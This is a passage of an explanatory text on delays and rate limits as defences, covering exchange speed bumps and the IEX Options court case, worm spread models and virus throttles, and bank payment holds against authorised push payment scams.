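Le Moign then separated options that trade on both exchanges from those that trade only on Eurex. For the shared options, Eurex's spreads narrowed by 8.5 per cent and the amount on offer at the best price rose by 17.3 per cent. For the Eurex-only options, a rough measure of high-frequency trading fell, but nothing else changed. This fits poorly with the theory that market makers offer better terms when there are fewer snipers, because the effect should then appear in both groups.

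Euronext improved as well. Its spreads narrowed by 7.2 per cent and the amount on offer rose by 23.7 per cent, although by the same measure high-frequency traders appeared to have moved there from Eurex. A model by Brolley and Cimon had instead predicted that spreads would widen on the exchange without the delay. In the model, better-informed traders move there from the delayed exchange, which makes the delayed exchange safer for market makers and the other one riskier. Investors as a group end up worse off, partly because waiting harms some of them.

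Le Moign suggests that the newcomers increased competition on Euronext, or that Eurex chose the wrong length of delay. Something unrelated may also have improved the market in these options in 2019. Whatever the explanation, the traders' apparent move is an example of displacement, in which attackers shift to a target that the defence does not cover. An exchange that measures only its own spreads would count their departure as a success even if they did the same harm on another exchange. Eurex was satisfied with the results and had extended the delay to all its share and index options by February 2022.

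### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy, batching orders over, say, a tenth of a second and matching them all at a single price. This removes most of the value of speed.

The market maker usually has time to cancel. If a sniper is 10 microseconds faster, that lead matters only when the cut-off falls between the sniper's message and the market maker's. If news arrives at random moments, this happens once in 10,000 times when the interval is a tenth of a second, and once in 1,000 when it is a hundredth of a second.

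Even if the cancellation arrives too late, snipers have to compete on price. In the earlier example, several snipers might reach the same auction, all wanting the shares offered at $50.00. The exchange no longer gives the shares to whoever arrives first, so the snipers have to outbid each other, and the price rises towards $50.10. The market maker then sells at about the right price and loses almost nothing. A sniper would still make the full profit only if it had no rivals in the auction.

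This makes a batch auction more robust than a speed bump. It doesn't need a formula that predicts prices, and the exchange doesn't have to decide who deserves protection. But the exchange has to rebuild its market around the auction, whereas a speed bump is a minor change, which is why Khapko and Zoican think speed bumps became more popular. They cite a laboratory study by Aldrich and López Vargas (2019) in which trading cost less in batch auctions than in a continuous market. Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2025) reports that traders entered more than 1,562 stocks in the periodic auctions on one of its US exchanges in September 2025. Those auctions run alongside a continuous market, however, where traders can still race.

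### The dispute over IEX Options

In January 2025, IEX applied to open an options exchange with the same 350-microsecond coil. Sniping may be a bigger problem in options than in shares. US exchanges list about 11,000 shares but 1.5 million options, and a change in one share's price can make quotes for thousands of options stale at once. Market makers supply more than 99 per cent of the quotes and open orders for options.

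The SEC, the US markets regulator, approved the plan on 18 September 2025, and its *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2025) explains how the repricing works. IEX's computers watch quotes on eleven other exchanges and use a standard pricing formula to work out when a share's price has moved so far that an option's price must soon follow. If the change would hurt a market maker that has opted in, IEX cancels or reprices its quote.

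Citadel Securities asked the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit to overturn the approval. The firm is a market maker and a leading high-frequency trader, and handles 30 per cent of US trading in share options, so it had a lot to lose if slower market makers became more competitive. The court rejected all five of its arguments on 29 May 2026.

Citadel's most basic complaint was that nobody had shown that latency arbitrage existed in options. IEX could not offer statistics like those it had for shares, because its options exchange did not exist yet. The court instead accepted the testimony of five market makers. One spent at least $10 million a year to reduce its losses to snipers, and another had left the business because of the cost of keeping up. These firms stood to gain from IEX's plan, but Citadel produced no evidence that they were wrong.

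The parties also disagreed about how often the repricing would affect ordinary investors. IEX calculated that it would act on quotes during less than 0.001 per cent of the trading day on average, though Citadel pointed out that for some options the figure was as high as 0.2 per cent, or about 47 seconds a day. Citadel argued that the share of orders mattered more than the share of time. It had a point, since the 24 per cent of trading that took place in 0.007 per cent of the day shows that a share of time can mislead. But a high share of orders would not have settled the matter either, because sniping orders cluster in the same moments. Neither side had shown how many of the affected orders came from ordinary investors, which is the figure needed to judge the effect on them.

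Citadel correctly called the repricing one-sided. IEX withdraws a stale quote when the market maker would lose from it but leaves it in place when the market maker would gain. The court replied that the law forbids only unfair discrimination. Market makers must keep quoting for most of the day, which exposes them to a risk that other traders can avoid, and investors should benefit if that risk falls.

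A related dispute was over whether brokers should have to send customers' orders to IEX. US rules generally require an exchange to respect a better price displayed elsewhere, and Citadel argued that this protection should not extend to quotes that might vanish while an order is in the coil. MEMX, a rival exchange, called them "maybe quotations". The SEC answered that on any exchange, a quote can disappear before an order arrives. The court ruled, based on the wording of the rules, that IEX's quotes qualify for protection. An investor who misses a price on IEX may still get a worse one if prices elsewhere have moved too.

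Citadel's last argument was that other exchanges could not compete with IEX. The court thought this unlikely because IEX, after years with the same delay, had only about 3 per cent of the stock market. By IEX's figures, its share had grown to 4.3 per cent of all US share trading in the third quarter of 2026, or 8.6 per cent of trading on exchanges. A 350-microsecond delay evidently doesn't keep traders away from an exchange, but IEX is still far from driving out its rivals.

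The ruling is weak evidence that the delay works. The judges had to decide whether the SEC's conclusions were reasonable given what it knew, and they said they did not have to decide whether those conclusions were the best reading of the evidence.

Better evidence may come soon. OCC (2026), the clearing house that guarantees US options trades, announced that IEX Options had opened on 2 October 2026, and IEX planned to add options in six stages by the end of that month. No trading results had appeared by early December. IEX publishes a list of the options for which repricing is available, so researchers will be able to compare spreads on those options with spreads on the exchange's other options. The comparison will need care because IEX chooses the options for which it expects repricing to be useful.

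### Abuses that don't depend on microseconds

A speed bump works against latency arbitrage because a stale price lasts so briefly. Most other ways of cheating in a market last longer. In spoofing, a trader posts large orders without intending to fill them, waits for others to conclude that demand is rising and move their prices, then cancels the orders and trades in the opposite direction. If the exchange holds every message for 350 microseconds, the sequence happens 350 microseconds later and deceives people just as well.

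The same applies to someone who has heard in confidence that one company will buy another next week. The information keeps its value until the announcement, so even a day's delay might not matter. Traders who promote a worthless share before selling it need hours or days for the rumour to spread, and those who trade with themselves to make a share look popular don't need to act before anyone else.

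An unequal speed bump could make spoofing safer for the spoofer, whose main risk is that somebody accepts the false offer before the spoofer can cancel it. An exchange that holds incoming orders for three milliseconds but lets cancellations through at once gives the spoofer three more milliseconds to cancel.

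## Attacks that win by spreading: worms, rate limits and containment

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone opening a file or clicking on a link. It uses every computer it takes over to attack others, whereas a trader who takes a stale quote profits once. Worms are a good test of what a rate limit can do because researchers measured several large outbreaks between 2001 and 2003 and then tested defences that slow infected machines down.

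### How a worm grows

Code Red and Slammer, two of the best-measured worms of that period, spread by sending messages called probes from infected machines to random internet addresses. Each worm took over any machine it reached that had a particular flaw. There are 2^32 such addresses, or about 4.3 billion, so if 360,000 machines have the flaw, about one probe in 12,000 reaches one of them.

Let K be the number of machines that one infected machine takes over per hour at the start of the outbreak. Later on, some probes reach machines that already have the worm, and these probes are wasted. If i is the infected fraction of all vulnerable machines, each copy of the worm takes over only K(1 − i) new machines an hour. Multiplying this by the fraction of machines that are spreading the worm gives its rate of growth:

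di/dt = K i (1 − i).

While i is small, 1 − i is close to 1 and the infected fraction grows in proportion to e^(Kt), doubling every ln 2 / K hours, or about 0.69/K. Growth is fastest when the worm has reached half the vulnerable machines, then slows because fewer targets are left. The equation comes from the study of infectious disease. It applies roughly to anything that copies itself at a steady rate, including malicious packages on npm (a public store of JavaScript code) and prompts that AI agents pass to one another.

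Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted this equation to Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers on 19 July 2001. They found that K was about 1.8 per hour, which means the number of infected machines doubled every 23 minutes. With 359,000 vulnerable machines, the equation predicts a peak of about 2,700 new infections a minute. CAIDA (2001), an internet measurement group, counted more than 359,000 infected computers in less than 14 hours and a peak of more than 2,000 new infections a minute, which is close for such a simple model.

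A version of Code Red from six days earlier never took over many machines, because a mistake in its random number generator made every copy try the same sequences of addresses. A worm's spread depends on new copies finding new machines to infect, and these mostly repeated the work of old ones.

Slammer, which appeared in January 2003, spread far faster. The whole worm fitted into one 376-byte message, and an infected machine could send the next copy without waiting for a reply. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. That doubling time corresponds to a K of about 294 per hour.

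At that rate, Slammer should have spread from one machine to 90 per cent of its victims in less than three minutes. It probably took longer because its own traffic clogged the network. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003), in *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, cite measurements of about 75,000 infected machines and an early average of 4,000 probes a second from each. Together those machines would have sent 300 million probes a second, but Cai, Hwang and colleagues (2005) give the actual peak as 55 million. The congestion acted as an accidental rate limit, which gave defenders about seven more minutes but also delayed everyone else's traffic.

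A worm could be faster still if its author listed vulnerable machines in advance, so that it didn't have to guess. Researchers call this a flash worm. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) simulated one that infected 95 per cent of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. Nobody had reported a real flash worm at the time.

### What is left for people to do

The last column of the table shows how long defenders have, counting from the first infection, to stop a worm before it infects more than 1 per cent of vulnerable machines. The figures for Code Red and Slammer come from the growth equation.

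| Worm | Doubling time | Time to infect most vulnerable machines | Time to infect the first 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red (2001) | 23 minutes | Under 14 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Slammer (2003) | 8.5 seconds | Under 10 minutes | 81 seconds |
| Flash worm (simulated) | – | 0.51 seconds | Under 0.51 seconds |

The staff of Schwartau's imaginary office need 9 minutes 10 seconds to respond to an alarm. They would have had plenty of time against Code Red, but Slammer would have infected nearly all the vulnerable machines by the time they finished. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) state in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that human response was ineffective.

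In practice even 4.6 hours was too short. In 2001, experts identified new worms mainly through informal email lists, which took hours at a minimum, according to Staniford and colleagues. Someone then had to act on the warning. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues concluded from the Code Red outbreak that system administrators could not routinely intervene in less than 24 hours.

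Code Red did give its victims a pause, because its author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight and start again on 1 August. When it returned, K had fallen from 1.8 to about 0.7, and the worm doubled once an hour, because the owners of slightly more than half the vulnerable machines had fixed them during the pause. But thousands of machines still had the flaw six weeks after the first outbreak, and Slammer later spread even though a fix for the flaw it exploited had been available for six months.

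Even automatic defences might be too slow against a flash worm, because they have to compare evidence from several places to detect an attack. The flash worm paper concludes that networks would have to hold back suspicious traffic until it had been checked. The hold could be very short, since software would do the checking. Unlike most of the holds discussed so far, it would have to be in place before the attack, because there would be no time to impose it afterwards.

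### How quickly a defence has to react

*Internet Quarantine* examined how fast an automatic system would need to be if people are too slow, without designing one. The researchers simulated outbreaks among 360,000 vulnerable machines and varied how long the system took to react, how it blocked the worm and how much of the internet it covered. Their "reaction time" runs from the infection of a machine until the block takes effect, so it corresponds to Schwartau's D + R.

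The researchers compared two ways of blocking. A blacklist blocks all traffic from machines known to have the worm, and needs a new entry for each infected machine. A content filter blocks any message that contains a recognisable piece of the worm's code, so a single description stops every copy. They first assumed that every machine on the internet took part and received each update at the same moment.

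Luck matters early in an outbreak. After four hours, a worm like Code Red had infected 55 per cent of vulnerable machines on average, but about 80 per cent in the fastest runs. The researchers therefore judged each defence by how it performed in at least 95 out of 100 runs, 24 hours after the start.

A blacklist contained the simulated Code Red only if it reacted within 20 minutes. Each infected machine sent 10 probes a second, which makes K in the growth equation about 3 per hour, somewhat higher than the rate measured in the real outbreak. An infected machine therefore took 20 minutes on average to find a victim. If the blacklist cuts it off after R hours, it has infected K × R others. When R is under 20 minutes, each machine infects fewer than one other on average, so the outbreak dies out. If the blacklist reacts more slowly, the worm keeps growing until it reaches every vulnerable machine.

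A content filter can take longer to react than a blacklist because one description of the worm is enough to block every copy. The worm spreads freely until the filter is ready and then stops everywhere. In simulation, a filter that reacted within two hours kept Code Red to 1 per cent of machines. But if a worm keeps altering its own code, the filter may need a new description for each copy, and then it works no better than a blacklist.

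| Probes per second from each infected machine | Longest reaction time, blacklist | Longest reaction time, content filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (like Code Red) | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | – | 2 minutes |

The times for Code Red would hold it to 1 per cent of machines, while those for 100 probes a second would allow 10 per cent. The paper elsewhere links the 18 minutes to 1 per cent, but the growth equation fits 10 per cent better. The worm in the last row has a K of about 300 per hour, almost the same as Slammer's. Even with a filter covering the whole internet, defenders would have had only about two minutes to detect Slammer, describe it and distribute the description.

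No real system covers every network, and the gaps matter a great deal. The researchers gave the filters two hours to react to Code Red and placed them at the edges of 75 per cent of the internet's member networks, chosen at random. The worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept it below 5 per cent, because those providers also carry traffic between other networks.

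Against a worm sending 100 probes a second, filters at the 100 best-connected providers could not keep infections below 18 per cent, even if they reacted in under a second, because about 1 per cent of the routes between vulnerable machines bypassed those providers. On a rough calculation, a worm that keeps 1 per cent of its original growth rate of 30 per hour still doubles about every two hours, or more than ten times a day. Once filters react almost instantly, only closing the remaining routes reduces infections further.

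### The virus throttle

All these reaction times depend on K. If every infected machine spread the worm ten times more slowly, a defence would have ten times as long to react. This is the idea behind the virus throttle, a rate limit that Williamson of Hewlett-Packard proposed in *Throttling Viruses* (2002).

An uninfected computer mostly contacts the same few machines, and seldom more than one new machine a second. Nimda, another worm from 2001, tried to contact hundreds of new machines a second. The throttle limits how fast a computer can contact new machines, which should hamper the worm and hardly affect the computer's owner. *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a version that works as follows.

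1. The throttle keeps a list of up to five addresses that the computer has contacted recently.
2. When a program asks for a connection to an address on the list, the throttle lets it through at once. It does the same for a new address if the list has a free place.
3. Any other request joins a queue.
4. Once a second, the throttle releases the request at the front of the queue, along with any others for the same address. That address replaces the oldest one on the list.
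5. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all further connections.

The last step, which was added to the original idea, turns a rate limit into a detector. Ordinary use produces short queues that soon clear. If a worm tries r new addresses a second and the throttle releases one, the queue grows by r − 1 a second and reaches the cut-off after about 100/(r − 1) seconds.

The tests agree well with this formula at moderate speeds. The formula predicts that the throttle will stop a worm making 20 attempts a second after 5.3 seconds. In the laboratory, it took 5.4 seconds, and the worm made five connections in that time. At two attempts a second, the formula predicts 100 seconds, and the test took 106. The throttle stopped Nimda in a quarter of a second, after one connection, and Slammer in 0.02 seconds, before it had made any.

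The throttle caused its users little delay. Williamson and his colleagues reported in Virus Bulletin that three people had used it for two months. It let 98 per cent of their more than 80,000 connections through without delay, the longest wait was five seconds, and the users noticed nothing. Three users are too few to show that it suits everyone. The throttle also doesn't suit some machines, such as web crawlers and the servers that look up internet addresses, because they have good reason to contact many new machines quickly.

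### When only some machines have the throttle

A throttle protects other computers, but the one it runs on can still catch the worm. Owners therefore have little selfish reason to install one, and many probably would not.

Suppose that half of all vulnerable machines have a throttle that cuts their rate of infection to a hundredth. The average machine then spreads the worm at

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505

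times the original rate. K falls by slightly less than half and the doubling time slightly less than doubles, although half the machines are spreading the worm 100 times more slowly. A perfect throttle would hardly improve on this, because it would lower K only to 0.5 of its value. The unthrottled machines do nearly all the infecting.

| Machines with a throttle | K as a share of its original value | Slammer's doubling time | Code Red's doubling time |
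|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8.5 seconds | 23 minutes |
| 50 per cent | 0.505 | 17 seconds | 46 minutes |
| 75 per cent | 0.258 | 33 seconds | 1.5 hours |
| 90 per cent | 0.109 | 78 seconds | 3.5 hours |
| 99 per cent | 0.020 | 7 minutes | 19 hours |
| All | 0.010 | 14 minutes | 39 hours |

Most of the benefit of throttling comes from the last few machines to be throttled. When 99 per cent of machines have a throttle, the remaining 1 per cent still cause about half of all infections.

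The table applies the same hundredfold cut to both worms so that they can be compared. A real limit of one new address a second would slow Code Red, which sent 10 probes a second, only tenfold, but would slow Slammer far more.

A proportional slowdown gives defenders the most extra time against the attacks that were already the slowest. Throttles on half the machines would double a worm's doubling time. Slammer would then take 161 seconds to infect 1 per cent of its targets instead of 81, and the extra time would be too little for people to respond. Code Red would take 9 hours instead of 4.6, which might give a well-prepared team time to install filters.

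Throttling worked less well on a real network than the formula suggests. Twycross and Williamson released Nimda among 16 computers and repeated each test ten times. Without throttles, the worm reached all of them in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines did not slow it. With throttles on three quarters, it infected only about half the machines in the same time, and with throttles on all 16 it did not spread.

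The likely reason is that Nimda targets nearby addresses more often than distant ones. On such a small network, a single unthrottled machine can find all the others, so halving the number of attackers makes little difference. The researchers considered this a harsh test. Their accounts differ on what happened with throttles on three quarters of the machines. Virus Bulletin reports that the worm reached every machine in about an hour, while Twycross and Williamson write that it had not done so after 70 minutes. Both accounts agree that throttles reduced the worm's traffic even when they didn't reduce infections. With throttles on half the machines, traffic fell by more than half, which matters when the traffic itself does much of the damage, as Slammer's did.

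### Slowing a worm until it dies out

A rate limit alone slows a worm but doesn't change how many machines it eventually infects. It can change that number if defenders are also cleaning infected machines. If they clean them at a rate γ, the number of infected machines grows at first only if the worm's infection rate K is larger than γ. A slowdown that brings K below γ therefore makes a growing outbreak shrink.

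Zou and colleagues studied a defence that could do this. It disconnects a computer as soon as its behaviour looks suspicious and reconnects it after ten seconds, even if nobody has checked it. In their example, modelled on Slammer, the system takes five seconds on average to notice an infected machine. Each infected machine therefore spreads the worm for an average of five seconds, then is isolated for ten, which reduces K to a third of its value.

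Without this defence, cleaning would have to take less than 14 seconds per machine on average to stop the simulated worm from growing. With it, the limit would be about 37 seconds by the paper's formulas. People couldn't work that fast in either case, but a slower worm would give them more time. For Code Red, with a K of 1.8 per hour, the defence would raise the limit from 33 minutes to about 100, which a company might achieve on its own network.

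Short isolation also reduces the harm from false alarms. Zou and colleagues assumed that the system would wrongly flag each healthy computer twice a day, so its owner would lose 20 seconds a day. The same number of false alarms would be intolerable if each computer had to stay offline until a technician checked it. Short isolation therefore lets defenders use a more sensitive detector, which may help more than the delay itself.

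Studies that measure only how fast a worm spreads can miss the disruption a defence causes. Briesemeister and Porras, in *Formally Specifying Design Goals of Worm Defense Strategies*, note that a system required only to isolate every infected machine could do so by disconnecting the entire network at the first sign of trouble, or by waiting until every machine had the worm and then isolating them all. They argue that a useful defence must leave at least some machines both uninfected and connected.

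### Worms that stay under the limit

The formula for the throttle's cut-off, 100/(r − 1), is undefined when r is 1. A worm that tries one new address a second never builds up a queue, so the throttle neither slows nor detects it. Williamson and his colleagues conceded that slow worms would get through, but thought other defences could deal with them.

For worms that guess addresses, this seems reasonable. If Code Red had made only one attempt a second, K would have been 0.3 per hour and the worm would have doubled every 2.3 hours. It would have needed 27 hours to reach 1 per cent of vulnerable machines, slightly longer than the 24 hours that Moore and colleagues considered the minimum for motivated specialists to prepare and distribute a cure. With a throttle on every machine, the attacker would have had to either accept quick detection or spread the worm slowly enough that people could just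 about keep up.

That trade-off depends on the attacker wasting almost every attempt. The throttle limits contacts, and a worm that tries addresses at random needs about 12,000 contacts to find each new victim. The same limit would hinder a worm with a list of its targets' addresses much less.

A worm might also spread without making any extra connections. Two years before they simulated flash worms, Staniford and colleagues described a hypothetical "contagion" worm that spreads only when an infected computer exchanges data with another during normal use. The number and pattern of connections stay the same, but some carry slightly more data.

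To estimate how far such a worm could spread, the researchers looked at file-sharing traffic at a large university in November 2001. About 5,800 of the university's computers used one family of file-sharing programs, and in a month they connected to 9 million different outside addresses. The researchers argued that if all these machines had the same flaw and the worm started on those 5,800, it could reach about 9 million computers within the month without making any unusual connections. It might spread faster, since each new victim would also pass it on.

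A throttle would barely slow this worm. The university's computers made between 5 and 10 million file-sharing connections a day, an average of at most about 1,700 per computer, or one every 50 seconds. The throttle allows a connection to a new address every second. Because the worm spreads over connections that users make themselves, a limit strict enough to slow it would also slow file sharing by the same amount.

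The estimate has weaknesses, which the researchers partly acknowledged. An address is not always a separate computer, other universities might have had different habits, and nobody had shown that one flaw would work against every copy of the software. But the argument against rate limits doesn't depend on the total, only on a popular program having a serious flaw and users who regularly connect to one another.

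A month gives defenders far more time than Slammer's ten minutes did. They could study the worm, write a filter and distribute it, provided someone noticed it early. In 2002, however, Staniford and colleagues knew of no intrusion detection system that could even interpret the file-sharing traffic in which this worm would have travelled. Researchers have since tested detectors for slow worms.

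## Attacks that must finish before someone notices: payment fraud and payment holds

Slowing a worm limits the damage even if nobody notices the worm. Stolen money keeps its value during a delay, so holding a payment helps only if someone recognises the fraud in time to stop the payment.

Who can recognise a fraudulent payment depends on the type of fraud. If a thief hijacks an account, the owner will know the payment is false as soon as they read a text message about it. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the thief deceives the victim into sending the money, for example by posing as the bank's security staff or advertising goods that don't exist. The victim already knows about the payment, so a text message adds no new information. The Reserve Bank of India's discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) describes account takeovers as negligible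 and most frauds as APP scams.

### The path of a stolen payment

A caller who claims to work for a bank's fraud department might persuade a customer to move £9,000 to a "safe account". The UK's Faster Payments system delivers the money almost at once. The account is a mule account, which thieves use to receive stolen money and pass it on, sometimes without its holder understanding this. The money then goes to "second-generation" mule accounts, which receive it from other mules, before it leaves the banking system as cash or cryptocurrency, or goes abroad.

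| Where the money is | Who might notice | What a hold can do |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the victim's account | The victim, or the victim's bank | Keep all of it there while the bank investigates |
| First mule account | The receiving bank | Freeze what has not yet moved on |
| Second-generation mule accounts | Several banks, each of which sees one part | Freeze some of it, if the banks can trace the links |
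| Cash, cryptocurrency or a foreign account | Usually nobody who can act in time | Very little |

If the mules forward the money every five minutes, it passes through three accounts in 15 minutes. If the victim reports the scam an hour after paying, UK rules give the victim's bank two more hours to notify the receiving bank. By the end of that time, the first mule account may have been empty for almost three hours.

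Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a consultancy's study for the UK's payments regulator, found that receiving banks returned only 16 per cent of the value that victims claimed. They returned at least some of the money in 28 per cent of cases. The recovery rate was 19 per cent for large banks that had belonged to an earlier voluntary refund scheme, but 5 to 6 per cent for small firms. The large banks may spot scams and raise the alarm sooner.

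A hold therefore works best on the victim's own account, where all the money is still together and one bank can stop it. Even there, the bank may hold the wrong payment, because some scammers have victims move money to another account in the victim's name at a second bank before sending it to a mule. The first transfer looks harmless to the first bank because the customer is paying themselves, so the second bank needs to intervene.

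Holding money after it arrives is legally harder, because UK banks normally have to make incoming payments available immediately. The FCA, which regulates UK financial firms, explains the exception in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). A receiving bank is not liable for a delay if releasing the money would break the laws on money laundering or terrorist financing, or if circumstances outside its control prevent it from working out whether it would. The delay has no fixed time limit, but the bank has to release the money as soon as it has cleared the payment.

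### Instant scores and late answers

Staff can't check every payment before it goes out, so banks use statistical models to choose which ones to hold. These models score each payment in a fraction of a second, using signs such as the amount, the payee and how the customer is using the device. One large bank told Frontier Economics that it runs 33 such models and passes the riskiest payments to staff. The RBI is building a prototype that would also send the payer's bank a risk score for the payee before the payment goes through.

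It often becomes clear only much later whether a score was right. A buyer whose shoes never arrive finds out within days or weeks, but someone who has put savings into a fake investment may watch imaginary profits grow for a year. Around the end of 2025, Frontier Economics collected data from UK banks on scam payments made between April and December 2023. Victims had reported 80 per cent of the known losses, by value, within six months of payment. The true share must be lower, since some victims had still not reported anything after two years.

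Victims take longest to report investment scams. Refundee, a company that helps victims claim refunds, told the evaluators that many of its 594 investment cases took 18 months or longer to report. People who hire such a company may have unusually difficult cases, so the typical lag could be shorter. But UK banks need not refund anyone who reports a scam more than 13 months after the last payment, so even a lag of 14 months could leave victims with no right to a refund.

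These lags affect the models, which banks train on past payments labelled as fraudulent or genuine. If a bank trains its model on last month's payments and counts every payment without a complaint as genuine, it mislabels many recent scams. If it waits six months for better labels, thieves may have stopped using the scams in the data, and about a fifth of the scam value is still mislabelled. Correct labels also arrive last for some of the costliest scams, such as investment fraud, which made up 29 per cent of APP losses in April 2023, more than any other type.

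Late reports also make a bank's defences look better than they are. One large bank reported detecting 53 per cent of the value of attempted scams in 2025 before the payments went through, so it missed £47 of every £100 in scams it knew about. If that £47 is only 80 per cent of the missed scams that will eventually be reported, the bank really missed about £59, and its detection rate was 47 per cent. The 80 per cent is an assumption taken from the 2023 data, but any late reports would mean the published rate was too high.

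A hold can help a bank learn sooner whether a payment is fraudulent. If staff phone the customer about a suspicious payment and they uncover a scam together, the bank has a reliable label within days. The bank learns much less if the customer insists the payment is fine and it releases the money.

### Three rules for holding payments

Governments and central banks have tried, or considered, very different ways of deciding which payments should wait.

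| | UK | Singapore | India (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the hold | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | A risky action, such as activating a new device | A payment of ₹10,000 or more |
| Length | Up to four business days | At least 12 hours | One hour |
| What happens if the customer does nothing | The bank must decide whether to pay | Normal payments resume | The payment goes through |

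The UK rule took effect on 30 October 2024. The FCA explains that a bank may hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order, but only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has acted fraudulently or dishonestly. The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day. If a customer orders a payment on a Friday, the bank has until the end of Monday to find grounds for suspicion and until the end of Thursday to resolve the matter.

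The bank needs objective facts to justify a hold, though it doesn't need proof. An unusual payment is not enough, because most people make one now and then. The bank may use the hold only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the payee's bank, and it must pay as soon as it establishes that the payment should go ahead. It also has to tell the payer about the delay and the reason, unless it suspects that the payer is involved or the law forbids a warning. If the delay causes the payer to incur interest or late fees, the bank has to cover them.

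Singapore instead ties the delay to specific events. According to the RBI, banks there must impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours when a customer activates digital banking on a new device, resets important login details or pays someone for the first time. During that period, they may block or limit outgoing payments. This works well against account hijacking, because a thief who sets up the victim's account on another phone has to wait half a day, and the real owner can object in that time if the bank sends an alert. But a victim who set up the phone on a scammer's instructions will not object.

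The RBI proposed a simpler test on 9 April 2026. Payments of ₹10,000 (about $100) or more from one account to another would wait for an hour, during which the payer could cancel for any reason. If the payment looked unusual, the bank could explain its concerns and ask for confirmation. Payments to merchants, recurring payments and cheques would be exempt. Payments above the threshold made up about 45 per cent of reported fraud cases but 98.5 per cent of the money lost.

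The central bank gave two reasons for the one-hour delay. Scammers pressure victims to act before they have time to think, and a pause might give the victim that time. The first hour is also the "golden hour" for stopping money before it disperses. Both reasons fit a scam in which a caller claims that thieves are emptying the victim's account right now, but neither fits one in which the scammer has spent six months winning the victim's affection, since another hour is unlikely to change the victim's mind.

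Customers would have been able to skip the wait by approving an urgent payment or a trusted payee in advance. The RBI admitted that fraudsters might persuade victims to do this. A caller who can talk someone into sending their savings to a stranger can probably talk them into giving that approval too. Fraudsters could also avoid the delay by keeping each payment below the threshold, since eleven payments of just under ₹10,000 would be enough to steal ₹100,000.

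India has since dropped the idea of a one-hour delay. Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026) reports that the draft rules of 23 November 2026 leave it out. The April paper had acknowledged that the delay would be costly to build, confuse customers and conflict with the purpose of instant payments, which may explain the decision. Under the draft, customers could set their own limits, disable payment channels at certain times of day and use a "stop switch" to block all new payments from their account. The switch could protect the money still in a victim's account but could not recover money already sent.

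The draft keeps one kind of wait, in which customers could name an adult who must approve any transfer above a limit they choose (Deccan Chronicle, *RBI Proposes 'Trusted Person' Approval For Online Fund Transfers*, 2026). The bank would cancel the transfer if this person did not approve it within an hour. This reverses the April proposal, under which a payment went ahead unless somebody objected. It also involves a person whom the scammer has not been manipulating.

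The scheme is voluntary, and people who believe they would never fall for a scam may not sign up. It also excludes transfers through UPI, India's popular instant payment system. Comments on the draft are due by 14 December, and the rules would take effect on 1 July 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block Digital Banking Debits Instantly* (2026).

### What happened in the UK

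Britain introduced longer holds as part of a larger package. Since 7 October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most victims of domestic APP scams, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Previously, many banks refunded victims under the voluntary scheme, but the receiving bank generally paid nothing. The new rule gave every bank a financial reason to look for mule accounts among its own customers.

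Frontier Economics compared scam payments made between April and December 2023, before banks knew the final rules, with those made in the first year of compulsory refunds. To treat both periods alike, it counted only scams that victims reported within six months. After adjusting for a regular summer peak, it found that losses had fallen by 21 per cent, or £6.1 million a month (£73 million a year). The estimate ranged from £5.5 million to £7 million a month when it changed the dates of the transition between the two periods.

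The fall is probably real, but nobody can say how much of it the package caused, because the rules applied to all banks at about the same time and left no unaffected group for comparison. Frontier Economics points out that scams might otherwise have increased, in which case the package's effect was larger than the measured fall. The banks with the most scams before the change tended to improve the most. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut the rate by between 52 and 94 per cent. This is consistent with the refunds giving the worst performers the strongest incentive, but banks tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway.

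The effect of the holds is even harder to isolate. The law that lengthened them took effect 23 days after the refund rule, too soon to separate the effects of the two by date. Banks were also making many other changes. Of the firms that described their work against outgoing scam payments, 20 had improved their monitoring, about 15 had changed their warnings, about 12 were contacting customers more often, and eight had introduced holds or pauses. One firm that added holds reported that its losses were about half the forecast, but the forecast was its own, and it had also introduced new models, clearer warnings and checks on incoming money.

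Some of the improvement came without delaying payments. One bank's app began to show customers whether the bank was really phoning them, and the bank added rules to detect payments typical of scam calls. Reports of scammers impersonating the bank fell by more than 70 per cent.

### The missing figures on false alarms

The holds themselves are hard to judge because banks gave Frontier Economics no comparable figures on how many payments they held, how many of those were scams or how long honest customers waited. Banks should have the data, because the FCA told them in November 2024 to record why they delayed each payment, for how long and whether it eventually went through.

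In the first year of compulsory refunds, about 90 of every million Faster Payments were scams that came to light within three months. Suppose a bank holds one payment in 1,000 and catches half of these scams. Out of a million payments, it holds 1,000, of which 45 are scams and 955 genuine. The average scam payment was £749, so if the bank convinces all 45 victims not to pay, it saves them roughly £34,000, or £34 for each payment it held.

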